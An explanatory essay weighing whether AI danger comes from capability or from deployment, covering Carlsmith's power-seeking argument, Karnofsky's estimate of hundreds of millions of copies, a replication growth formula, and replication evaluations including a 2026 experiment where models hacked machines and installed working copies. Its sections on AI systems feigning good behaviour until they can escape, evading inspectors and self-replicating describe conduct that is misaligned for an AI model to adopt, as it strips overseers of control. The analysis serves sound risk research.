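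The study bases its argument on a review of other people's statements and doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. The top level is also hard to apply. A coding agent writes new code even when a programmer approves every step, so the table seems to put it at the top although a person is in control. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code beyond predefined constraints, which is a better test. By that test, an agent that can run any code inside a sealed computer isn't fully autonomous.

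They also warn that errors build up when an agent takes many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a task takes 100 steps. If nobody corrects it, the agent finishes without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a person checks every step and catches nine mistakes in ten, the figure rises to about 90 percent (0.999¹⁰⁰). But a model that made a tenth as many mistakes would do just as well without supervision. For honest mistakes, then, supervision and ability can substitute for each other, and it may be reasonable to give a more reliable model a level of autonomy that would be reckless for a less reliable one.

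Mitchell and colleagues give a historical example of a mistake that is unacceptable even if it is unlikely. In 1980, American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The error was dangerous because of what the computers were connected to, but they couldn't launch anything themselves and people had a few minutes to check, so it did no harm.

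### Accidents that no single part causes

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained why such minutes matter in *Normal Accidents* (1984). One of his main cases was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where several ordinary faults together wrecked the reactor. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. It appeared shut in the control room because the indicator light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

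Perrow attributed accidents like this to two properties of the whole system, complex interaction and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so confusion in one department can usually wait until next week. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. Perrow expected that in a system with both properties, small failures would sooner or later combine into a large one. He called these accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they come from the way the system is built. Extra safety devices may not prevent them, since each device adds more interactions.

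AI agents working for different organisations could form a system of this kind. Imagine 200 hospitals that use the same agent to manage their drug stocks. One night a supplier's catalogue starts counting a drug in boxes of ten instead of single vials. A hospital that uses 50 vials a day has 600, enough for twelve days. Its agent now reads the stock as 60 vials instead of 60 boxes and concludes that the drug will run out tomorrow. It orders 1,500 vials, a month's supply, but the supplier's system processes the order as 1,500 boxes.

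The other hospitals' agents do the same within minutes. The supplier's sales agent receives orders far beyond what it can fill, infers an emergency, and starts rationing. The hospitals' agents treat the rationing as confirmation of a shortage and order more elsewhere. Each hospital's payment agent then detects highly unusual spending and freezes the purchasing account, which is the correct response to suspected fraud. The freeze also blocks an order for a second drug, which really is running out, and by morning some wards have none of it.

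Apart from the mix-up over units, every agent did something sensible with the information it had. The interaction was complex because nobody had thought of the two drugs as connected until the frozen account linked them. The coupling was tight because the agents acted within minutes, at an hour when no pharmacist was awake to check the shelf. A rule that large orders wait until morning would have stopped the sequence.

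More capable agents might have helped at the start, since a careful one would have questioned why the stock had fallen by 90% overnight. They would have helped less later, because the supplier's agent would have needed information from inside the hospitals to tell 200 mistaken orders from 200 real ones.

Other researchers have disputed Perrow's claim that such accidents are unavoidable. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents, and credited constant training and a culture in which anyone can raise an alarm. This is a good reason to doubt his claim, but organisations running AI agents mostly lack those habits. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, finds that security teams often lack AI expertise, lines of authority are unclear, and plans for responding to AI incidents are immature.

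### The threats this view puts first

The hospitals in the example would recover from a cascading failure in days. To become a catastrophe, the failure would have to hit power, payments and communications together and outlast their backups. Perrow's theory explains how failures combine, but it gives no reason to expect them to keep spreading until recovery is impossible.

The second threat is fraud and manipulation in bulk. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents could tailor false information to particular people, post it on several platforms, or carry out automated attacks. A human fraudster who talks to 20 people a day and deceives one in a thousand finds a victim about every seven weeks. Ten thousand agents, each talking to 20 people a day and half as persuasive, would find a hundred victims daily. In this example quantity more than makes up for a lack of skill, though it might not against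 a well-defended target. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that British financial authorities warned in May 2026 about AI models' cyberattack abilities. They cited greater speed and scale and lower cost, but also skill beyond that of a trained human, so their warning supports both views.

Errors can also repeat across millions of decisions. If a hundred officials assess benefit claims, they make different mistakes, and a claimant who appeals will probably get a different official. If one model assesses every claim, it may make the same mistake about the same kind of person every time, including on appeal. Chan and colleagues point out that this sort of harm can come from decisions that each seem unimportant. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Programs with little or no general intelligence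 have also caused damage through computer worms, market crashes and automated debt notices.

The slowest threat is that people lose their say in decisions. Chan and colleagues describe how separate groups might each hand more important work to AI because it is cheaper or more effective. No group's decision poses enough risk to make that group stop, but together these decisions leave people with less and less to decide. For example, if a government let an AI system set tax policy, voters could still see each new tax rate but might not be able to find out what long-term plan it served. Chan and colleagues argue that a community governs itself only if it understands why decisions are made. Control might instead pass to the few people who build and own the systems.

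People can lose influence over decisions while keeping the formal authority to make them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems already work as decision-makers in this sense, because they shape the choices people then make. A loan officer who sees only the applicants a credit model has approved makes the final decision, but has no chance to approve anyone the model rejected.

Gradually handing decisions to AI systems is the slow route to lasting loss that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, and it is the deployment view's strongest case for permanent harm. The harm would be permanent only if people failed to take the decisions back after things went wrong, and that failure is still a forecast. Chan and colleagues themselves stress that handing over power is not inevitable.

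### Whether operators can choose

This argument assumes that organisations can decide how much autonomy to give their systems, but competition may leave them little choice. Chan and colleagues expect firms with more agentic systems to make more profit, because such systems need less human work and may find better solutions. They also expect armed forces to fear falling behind rivals whose machines don't wait for human decisions. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues reported that companies were still holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, for fear of emptied bank accounts. Companies are likely to hold back only until a competitor releases such an agent.

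Narayanan and Kapoor concede that when a person has to approve every action, usually either the person stops checking carefully or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. But they argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that accidents provoke a backlash, as they did with nuclear power.

How well this reply works depends on who pays for the accidents. Suppose human approvals cost a firm $1 million a year, and dropping them adds a 5 percent yearly chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, more than the firm saves, so society is worse off. But if outsiders bear nine tenths of the damage, the firm expects to lose only $500,000 and comes out ahead. It can then cut its prices, which gives its rivals a reason to drop approvals too. A law that made the firm pay for all the damage would make dropping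 approvals unprofitable. oliviahelens adds that AI developers may also accept errors because they want to reach superintelligence first. Liability would do little about that motive, or about military competition, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their analysis.

The objection shows that a single firm's good intentions are a weak safeguard. It doesn't show that the danger lies in the model, because the harm in these cases would still come from removing the approvals. But if competition pushed every firm to give its systems the same high level of autonomy, capability would explain more of the difference between outcomes.

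### Models at work before release

The other difficulty concerns the claim that risks arrive with deployment rather than development. Developers use their own models before anyone else does. AI Futures Project argues that the stages that usually delay a model's effects hardly exist inside an AI company. The company's staff are experts, regulation is light, and nothing prevents them from using a new model immediately. They also have a strong reason to, because the model can help them build the next one. By the time a regulator or customer sees a model, agents based on it may have been writing the company's code for months.

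A defender of the deployment view can reply that internal use is also deployment. An agent that works on a company's training code has permissions, a speed and a number of running copies, and the company can limit each of them. That seems right, and it means that safeguards should apply from the first internal use. But it makes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much less reassuring, because most of the checks they rely on come later, when products, customers and courts are involved. Inside the company, the only checks may be the controls set by a developer that is in a hurry.

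Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt that internal use would lead to superintelligence. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that better technical design can't remove the outside bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself. A company that hands its research to its own models is making a deployment decision in the hope of getting a more capable model, so danger from intelligence and danger from how systems are run are hardest to separate in this case.

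## Middle positions: combined properties and large numbers of human-level systems

Several writers think the danger depends on both a system's capability and how people run it. Some hold that a permanent catastrophe would require a particular combination of properties. Others think that systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them.

### Danger from a combination

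In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes a kind of system that could threaten all of humanity. It would have advanced capability, meaning it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring great power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It would also make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world, which Carlsmith calls agentic planning. Finally, it would have strategic awareness, meaning its model of the world is accurate enough to show what the system could achieve by gaining power over people.

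A system could meet all three conditions without being superintelligent, or even as good as a person at most tasks. Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold and accepted that some systems above it might not be very threatening. He doubted that anyone could name a level of capability both necessary and sufficient for danger.

Systems that lack one of the conditions show what each contributes. The Go program AlphaGo makes plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. It can't work out that more computing power would help it win or that people could switch it off. Carlsmith thought self-driving cars probably lacked strategic awareness too. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't doing agentic planning, because the plan doesn't serve any objective of the model's. A system without advanced capability might try to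 gain power but would probably fail. Carlsmith compared this to a great hacker who writes badly and tries to gain power through journalism.

Systems like these can still do serious harm. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town might die. But the system doesn't try to get more computers or to stop anyone from replacing it, so the harm is limited by the power it already has, and people can correct the fault. He predicts that harm becomes permanent only when a system tries to gain and keep power. Likewise, the ordering agents in the hospital example could do no more damage than their purchasing accounts allowed.

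Like Bostrom, Carlsmith expects such a system to have a reason to seek power if its objective is flawed, and thinks its circumstances will affect how far it goes to get it. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Power might likewise be easy for an AI system to get, because the system is very capable or because its owners have already given it most of the access it needs.

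The argument could fail if training produced planners that never consider seeking power. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but difficult, since such a system would have to keep overlooking a useful option it could see. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. That is far below MIRI's figure, partly because he multiplies the chances of several things that would all have to happen, including people wanting to build planners. Companies now sell agents that plan over many steps, so that part of his argument looks stronger.

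Carlsmith's three conditions all describe the system itself, and even a system that can only answer questions may count as a planner. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a combination that includes a property of how the system is deployed. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems with high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, by which he means skill at cognitive tasks. If any of the three is missing, he expects people to be able to manage the risks, though sometimes only with great effort.

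| Missing property | Aguirre's example | How he would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A capable, general system that only answers questions | Useful, but needs careful management |
| Generality | A self-driving car | Existing safety rules, without extra liability |
| Intelligence | A reliable but limited personal assistant | Lower liability |
| None | A system that can do nearly all intellectual work without help | Nobody should build it unless they can show that it is safe |

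If only the combination is dangerous, the properties multiply each other's effects. On an invented scale, danger could equal intelligence times autonomy, each scored from 0 to 10. Deploying a system with an autonomy of 10 instead of 1 would then add 9 points of danger if its intelligence is 1, and 90 points if its intelligence is 10. This may explain why people who study today's weaker systems and people who worry about much stronger ones disagree about how much autonomy matters.

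Aguirre admits two complications. He would give an expert virology system extra scrutiny even if it were narrow and only answered questions, because attackers could use its answers. So combining the three properties explains loss of control better than it explains misuse. He also warns that pushing any one of the properties very far tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build an extremely capable general system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

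The second complication favours the capability view. The company with the coding model can turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and a program that keeps giving it the next step, but making a weak agent highly intelligent might take years of research and an expensive training run. A capable model without autonomy is therefore much closer to the dangerous combination than a weak autonomous system is, and anyone who obtains a copy of the model can add the autonomy.

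### Overpowering people by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky set aside why AI systems might attack humanity and asked whether they would win. He thought they could, even if each was only about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer, because there could be so many of them.

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Once the training is over, the company still has the computers and can use them to run copies. The number of copies they could run for a year is:

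copies = training compute ÷ (compute per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Computing is measured in FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He based these figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates computing needs by comparison with the human brain, and he imagined the system arriving in about 2036. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so the sum is:

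10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million copies

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. These comparisons understate the work the copies could do, because a copy can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. On that basis, 320 million copies would do the work of about 1.4 billion employees.

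He regarded this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the same ones. He asked readers to imagine a similar number of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if none of the attackers were a genius.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a smaller but much more capable population (Amodei, 2026). He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks. The resources used to train it could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of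 geniuses in a datacenter".

A million instances at 10 times human speed would do as much work as 10 million people, and three million at 100 times human speed would do as much as 300 million. The top of Amodei's range is therefore about as much labour as Karnofsky's estimate, but from far fewer and far more capable workers. Amodei says this level of AI is the one that raises his concerns about civilisation. His definition combines intelligence, autonomy, access, speed and scale, so it doesn't show which of them would worry him alone. Karnofsky's argument is a better test because he keeps ability at the human level and increases only the numbers.

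### Whether the numbers would be enough

Karnofsky's estimate depends on the ratio between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Aguirre gives rough figures for real models in early 2025, which produce very different results in the same formula:

| Training compute | Compute per second for one copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP (Karnofsky's assumption) | 10¹⁴ FLOP | 320 million copies for a year |
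| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 3,200 copies for a year |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 32 copies for a year |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 copy for 12 days |

The last row uses Aguirre's estimate that OpenAI's o3 needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to match a person's speed on hard puzzles, which it solved by producing a great deal of intermediate reasoning. If human-level work always required that much computing, a company that had trained one system would have far too few computers to run large numbers of them.

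Karnofsky expected the training run a decade after 2025, so the figures for 2025 aren't a fair test of it. If training compute grew ten-thousandfold, from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP, and a copy still needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the company could run 32 million copies for a year. If each copy instead needed a hundred times as much compute, the company could run only about 320,000.

Companies can also run copies on more computers than they used for training. Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of 200,000 running instances of GPT-5 is much higher than any 2025 result in the table. The computing needed for a given level of performance also falls. Aguirre cites figures suggesting that a newer model performed about as well as the original GPT-4 with around a tenth of the computing. Even so, the number of copies could plausibly be a thousand times smaller than Karnofsky supposed. A few hundred thousand human-level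 workers would be enough to staff a very large company but not to outnumber humanity.

Another objection is that much important work has to wait for physical processes. Suppose developing a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of growing cells, running trials and building a factory. If AI systems did the thinking a hundred times faster, the drug would still take just over eight years. A million extra researchers wouldn't make the patients in a trial recover sooner. Amodei accepts that the world's response time may limit his fast instances.

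Karnofsky can reply that a hostile population of AI systems wouldn't need to speed everything up, since writing software, trading shares and persuading people all happen largely on computers. He also expects people to put AI systems in charge of many robots and weapons because it is profitable, so the systems may not have to build their own. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the threat depend on what people have already connected to AI.

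A large population of AI systems would also have to act together against humanity, and Karnofsky's argument starts from the premise that it would. If different companies' systems had different aims, or if most of them did what their users wanted, people could use some systems to resist others. He answers that this balance of power would be no protection if AI systems as a group had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate, which is true but restates the premise.

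Copies of one model may cooperate. Carlsmith notes that a system pursuing an objective has a reason to help systems with similar objectives, including copies of itself. If they do cooperate, a world that relies on one popular model would be more dangerous than one with many different models. But copies don't always have the same aims, since two of them may be negotiating for opposite sides of a contract. Copies that cooperated would also have to plan without their owners noticing, which is harder for millions of systems than for one.

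People could also turn the computers off, so Karnofsky, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expects hostile systems to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run. He compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid fighting the government until they see a chance of winning together. Small incidents might therefore give little warning of a large one.

He doesn't think keeping the population small would remove the danger. If people restricted human-level AI to a few computers, most of the world's computers would still be available for rent or vulnerable to hacking, and a single escaped copy could use them to make more. In this version of the argument, the first copy creates the large population, so the danger depends on whether that copy can escape and multiply.

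### Speed and numbers as forms of intelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests that much of this dispute may be about words. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however long they take.

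On this definition, Karnofsky's population could itself be a superintelligence, even though none of its members is one. So people who say the danger comes from superintelligence and people who say it comes from huge numbers of human-level systems might be describing the same thing.

Large numbers alone don't make a group a collective superintelligence, though. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition, which requires the whole group to vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. The 200 hospital agents that placed the same mistaken order were numerous and fast, but together they were no better at thinking than one of them. Even 320 million human-level copies might not meet the definition at first, because humanity has billions of people and centuries of practice at organising them. Amodei's country of geniuses more plausibly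 meets it.

Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, where a person running at ten times normal speed would finish ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do almost anything an equivalent group can, without spending time on communication. A group may still do better if its members know different things, but copies of one model mostly know the same things.

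If Bostrom is right, people can still disagree about how to control each form of superintelligence. A company can halve the number of copies by switching off half its chips, and it can slow the rest down. Quality is part of the model, so a thief who steals one copy gets the model's full quality. The deployment view's safeguards therefore work more directly against speed and numbers than against quality.

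A competent person can understand any single piece of work by a human-level system, so supervising a large population mostly requires enough inspectors. If one piece of work in a hundred contained sabotage, an inspector who checked a thousand at random would expect to find about ten cases. With a quality superintelligence, the inspector might see sabotage and not recognise it. Random checks are good at finding frequent misbehaviour, but they would not predict a revolt by Karnofsky's population if it did honest work until then.

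A company that tests one copy of a model before release may learn how intelligent it is, but not what a million copies could do together. Someone who worries about how intelligent a single system is would put more effort into testing the model, while someone who worries about the combined power of many copies would also want to test large groups and limit their size.

The most important remaining disagreement is about how quickly one form could produce another. Bostrom argues that the three forms are good at different tasks, but that each could eventually build the others and so do what they can do. A large population of human-level researchers might design a smarter model, and a smarter model might find cheaper ways to run a large population. Limiting only numbers or only quality would achieve little if this happened within weeks, but if it took decades, people could deal with the first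 form before the next arrived.

Readers of the guide argued about this using the history of science. One calculated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Another, who had worked on the material graphene, replied that the easy experiments were gone and each new one was much harder than the last. The calculation is weak evidence because it depends on which discoveries people count as important. But both arguments suggest that 300 million extra researchers would make much less than 300 million times as much progress. Separately, extra attempts can probably replace skill better in some tasks than in others.

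### When self-replication leads to growth

A population of AI systems could also grow without anyone deciding to run more copies. Computer worms have spread in this way for decades, but a worm only follows its instructions, whereas an AI agent could change its approach when something blocked it. Whether the population grows depends on a condition that also applies to infectious diseases. Each copy must set up more than one successor, on average, before someone removes it:

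R = n × p × L

Here n is the number of suitable computers a copy finds each day, p is the chance that it installs a working copy on one of them, L is the number of days it lasts, and R is the average number of successors per copy. If R is above 1, the population tends to grow until it runs out of computers or people get better at removing copies. If R is below 1, the population dies out.

Suppose a copy finds one suitable computer every five days, succeeds a third of the time and lasts ten days. R is then about 0.67. A hundred such copies would set up about 67 successors, those would set up about 44, and the total would approach 300 before the last one disappeared. They could do a lot of damage, but they wouldn't take over the world's computers. If each copy found a computer every two days, R would be about 1.67, and a hundred copies would produce more than 16,000 in the tenth generation.

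Both capability and deployment affect this result. A more capable agent may find more computers, succeed more often and hide for longer. Better security reduces all three, as does a quick response once people know what to look for. An agent that can copy itself in an hour may still fail to spread if no suitable computers are available.

A copy also needs computing power for as long as it runs. It can pay for this, persuade someone else to pay, or use a computer without permission. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) estimate that a small but capable model needs hardware that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At the lower price, one copy would cost about $730 a month, and Karnofsky's 300 million copies would cost about $2.6 trillion a year.

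A human-level system could easily earn more than a dollar an hour, at least until millions of copies were competing for the same work. A weaker system might not, and would then have to rely on stolen computing power, which the owner could notice and take back. Higher ability therefore makes it easier for a population to pay for its own computing power as well as to spread.

### What replication tests have found

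Researchers began by working out which skills an agent would need. Beth Barnes heads METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), she said her team starts with a story about how something very bad could happen, works out what a model would have to do in it, and turns those activities into experiments. In November 2024 METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication. According to Air and colleagues, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat in this analysis.

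The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, then divided the problem into parts. Its 2025 RepliBench tests cover obtaining resources and a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. This scoring is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

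RepliBench also tests each skill separately, but a replicating agent needs all of them. If an agent had a 60 percent chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes results from the third quarter of 2025, the best models were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the computers. AISI warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed there.

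In 2025, another team tested the whole process from an easier starting point and got a more worrying result. Air and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues gave a fairly small model direct access to the target computer, and it copied itself 70 percent of the time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* counts this experiment as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't, so it rates the evidence as "speculative". The two results are compatible, though, because copying a model onto a computer it can already access is much easier than obtaining the computer. That review covers models only up to mid-2025.

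Agents may also do worse when something tries to stop them. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) compared agents that had to keep a busy service running with agents that faced termination. The agents facing termination succeeded much less often, and many models never succeeded under that threat. Those that did succeed scored higher on a measure of excess copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a similar test, in which an automatic process keeps shutting services down to free up resources. These tests come closer to the growth condition than a test on an undisturbed computer, because they include removal as well as copying.

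In May 2026 Air and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, published the first experiment in which models broke into a computer, installed a working copy of a model there, and had that copy repeat the process. Success rates rose quickly from one generation of models to the next:

| Model | Release | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
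| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These figures leave out attempts in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a working copy in only 15 percent of all its runs. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, instead of copying themselves. A small Qwen model did copy itself, and its success rate was 33 percent, the same as GPT-5.4's with refusals excluded.

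The results partly support the capability view, because the success rate rose more than tenfold between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 when only the model changed. But the small Qwen model shows that replication doesn't require the most capable system. Once an ability appears in small models that anyone can download, restricting the strongest models can't contain it. The newest model in the experiment came out in March 2026, so current models would probably do better.

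In the most striking run, the small Qwen model received a single instruction and, without further human help, spread across four computers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. Each copy set up one successor, so the copies formed a chain rather than a growing population.

Air and colleagues also made the task much easier than it would be outside a laboratory. They built the target computers with a simple weakness, no defences and the specialised chips that a copy needs, and they told the agent where to find them. Few computers on the internet both have those chips and are easy to break into. The researchers think finding such computers is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world.

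Their other measurements show why that obstacle matters so much. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite ten days as the typical time a company takes to detect an intrusion. With a one-in-three success rate and ten days before removal, R would exceed 1 if each copy found a suitable computer more than once every three and a third days. If defenders removed copies within a day, each copy would have to find more than three a day. The experiment didn't measure how often an agent could find a suitable computer, so it can't show whether R exceeds 1 for today's models.

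While these abilities were improving, AI companies reduced the role of replication in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally treated replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a model's release.

The tests measure whether models can replicate when told to. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tasks rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of models escaping on their own initiative, but not about the risk of people deliberately releasing a replicating agent, because they can tell it to replicate, as the researchers did with a single instruction.

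## What simple automated systems have already done

Programs copied themselves from computer to computer decades before anyone tested whether a language model could. Other simple programs have lost large sums on the stock market or billed people for debts they didn't owe. None of them had general intelligence, so they are a good test of whether great harm requires it.

### Copying: the Morris and Slammer worms

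On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. He wanted to show how weak the network's security was without disrupting anyone's work. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against conviction, describes what went wrong. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, and normally did not copy itself if the answer was yes. Morris worried that defenders would make their computers answer yes falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

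He underestimated how often copies of the worm would check the same computer. A computer that received 70 checks an hour would gain ten extra copies an hour, and those copies would send out checks of their own. Computers across the country slowed down and crashed.

GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), the official inquiry by the US Congress's audit office, gives the usual figure of 6,000 infected computers but traces it to press accounts. Those accounts reportedly applied one university's infection rate to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000 and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. Most of the cost was staff time, and the worm destroyed no files.

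Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting, which also cut them off from news of a repair. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late. Teams at Berkeley and MIT isolated a copy of the worm, studied its design and worked out how to stop it, according to an account published by the RFC Editor, which looks after the internet's technical documents. Most sites were clean within two days.

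Better passwords and faster fixes for software flaws would have prevented much of the worm's spread. A more capable worm would have done more harm in the long run, because it could have detected that machines were slowing down, copied itself less often and stayed hidden.

Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was much faster. The program was 376 bytes long, about the length of three or four sentences. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and did nothing except send copies of itself to random internet addresses. It could infect a vulnerable machine with a single message, without waiting for a reply as earlier worms had to, so it sent messages as fast as the connection allowed.

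*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) measured the worm's growth from the messages that reached unused parts of the internet. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. The number infected doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, fast enough to go from one machine to 75,000 in a little over two minutes. Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled every 37 minutes, would have needed about ten hours. Slammer's growth soon slowed because its copies used up the available bandwidth, but it still reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

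The growth condition for replicating AI agents also applies to Slammer. Each copy initially infected about seven machines a minute, so defenders would have had to remove each copy within about nine seconds to keep R below 1. Many sites were blocking Slammer's messages within an hour, which is fast for people. That relieved the congestion, but the worm had already infected almost every machine it could.

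The Slammer worm did harm through the traffic it generated, although its code contained no instructions to damage anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failed cash machines and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Installing a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier would have protected every infected machine. The attack took little skill. Slammer's author made two mistakes in the code that chose addresses, so each copy could reach only part of the internet, but the worm still spread around the world in ten minutes.

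### Speed: the 2010 crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked an index of large American companies. It used a simple program that aimed each minute to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

The rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. But much of the trading that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers can buy a contract and sell it again within a fraction of a second, so the same contracts were counted repeatedly. If trading rises in this way from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program's sales rise from 900 to 4,500, even if no new investor wants to buy.

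*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the afternoon from detailed trading records. The contract fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and by the end the number of offers to buy was less than 1 percent of what it had been that morning. The exchange's computers then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied, and the contract rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

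Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000, according to the official summary that TraderPlanet reproduces. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange that paused trading, responded by urging regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

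MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports the regulators' finding that the same company had made a similar sale before, partly by hand, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the program sold that many within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This is only a rough guide to what speed contributed, because traders were already unusually nervous that day and speed may not fully explain the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it. The program didn't need to understand markets to avoid the crash. A minimum price would probably have been enough, and a person watching the price could have stopped a slower sale.

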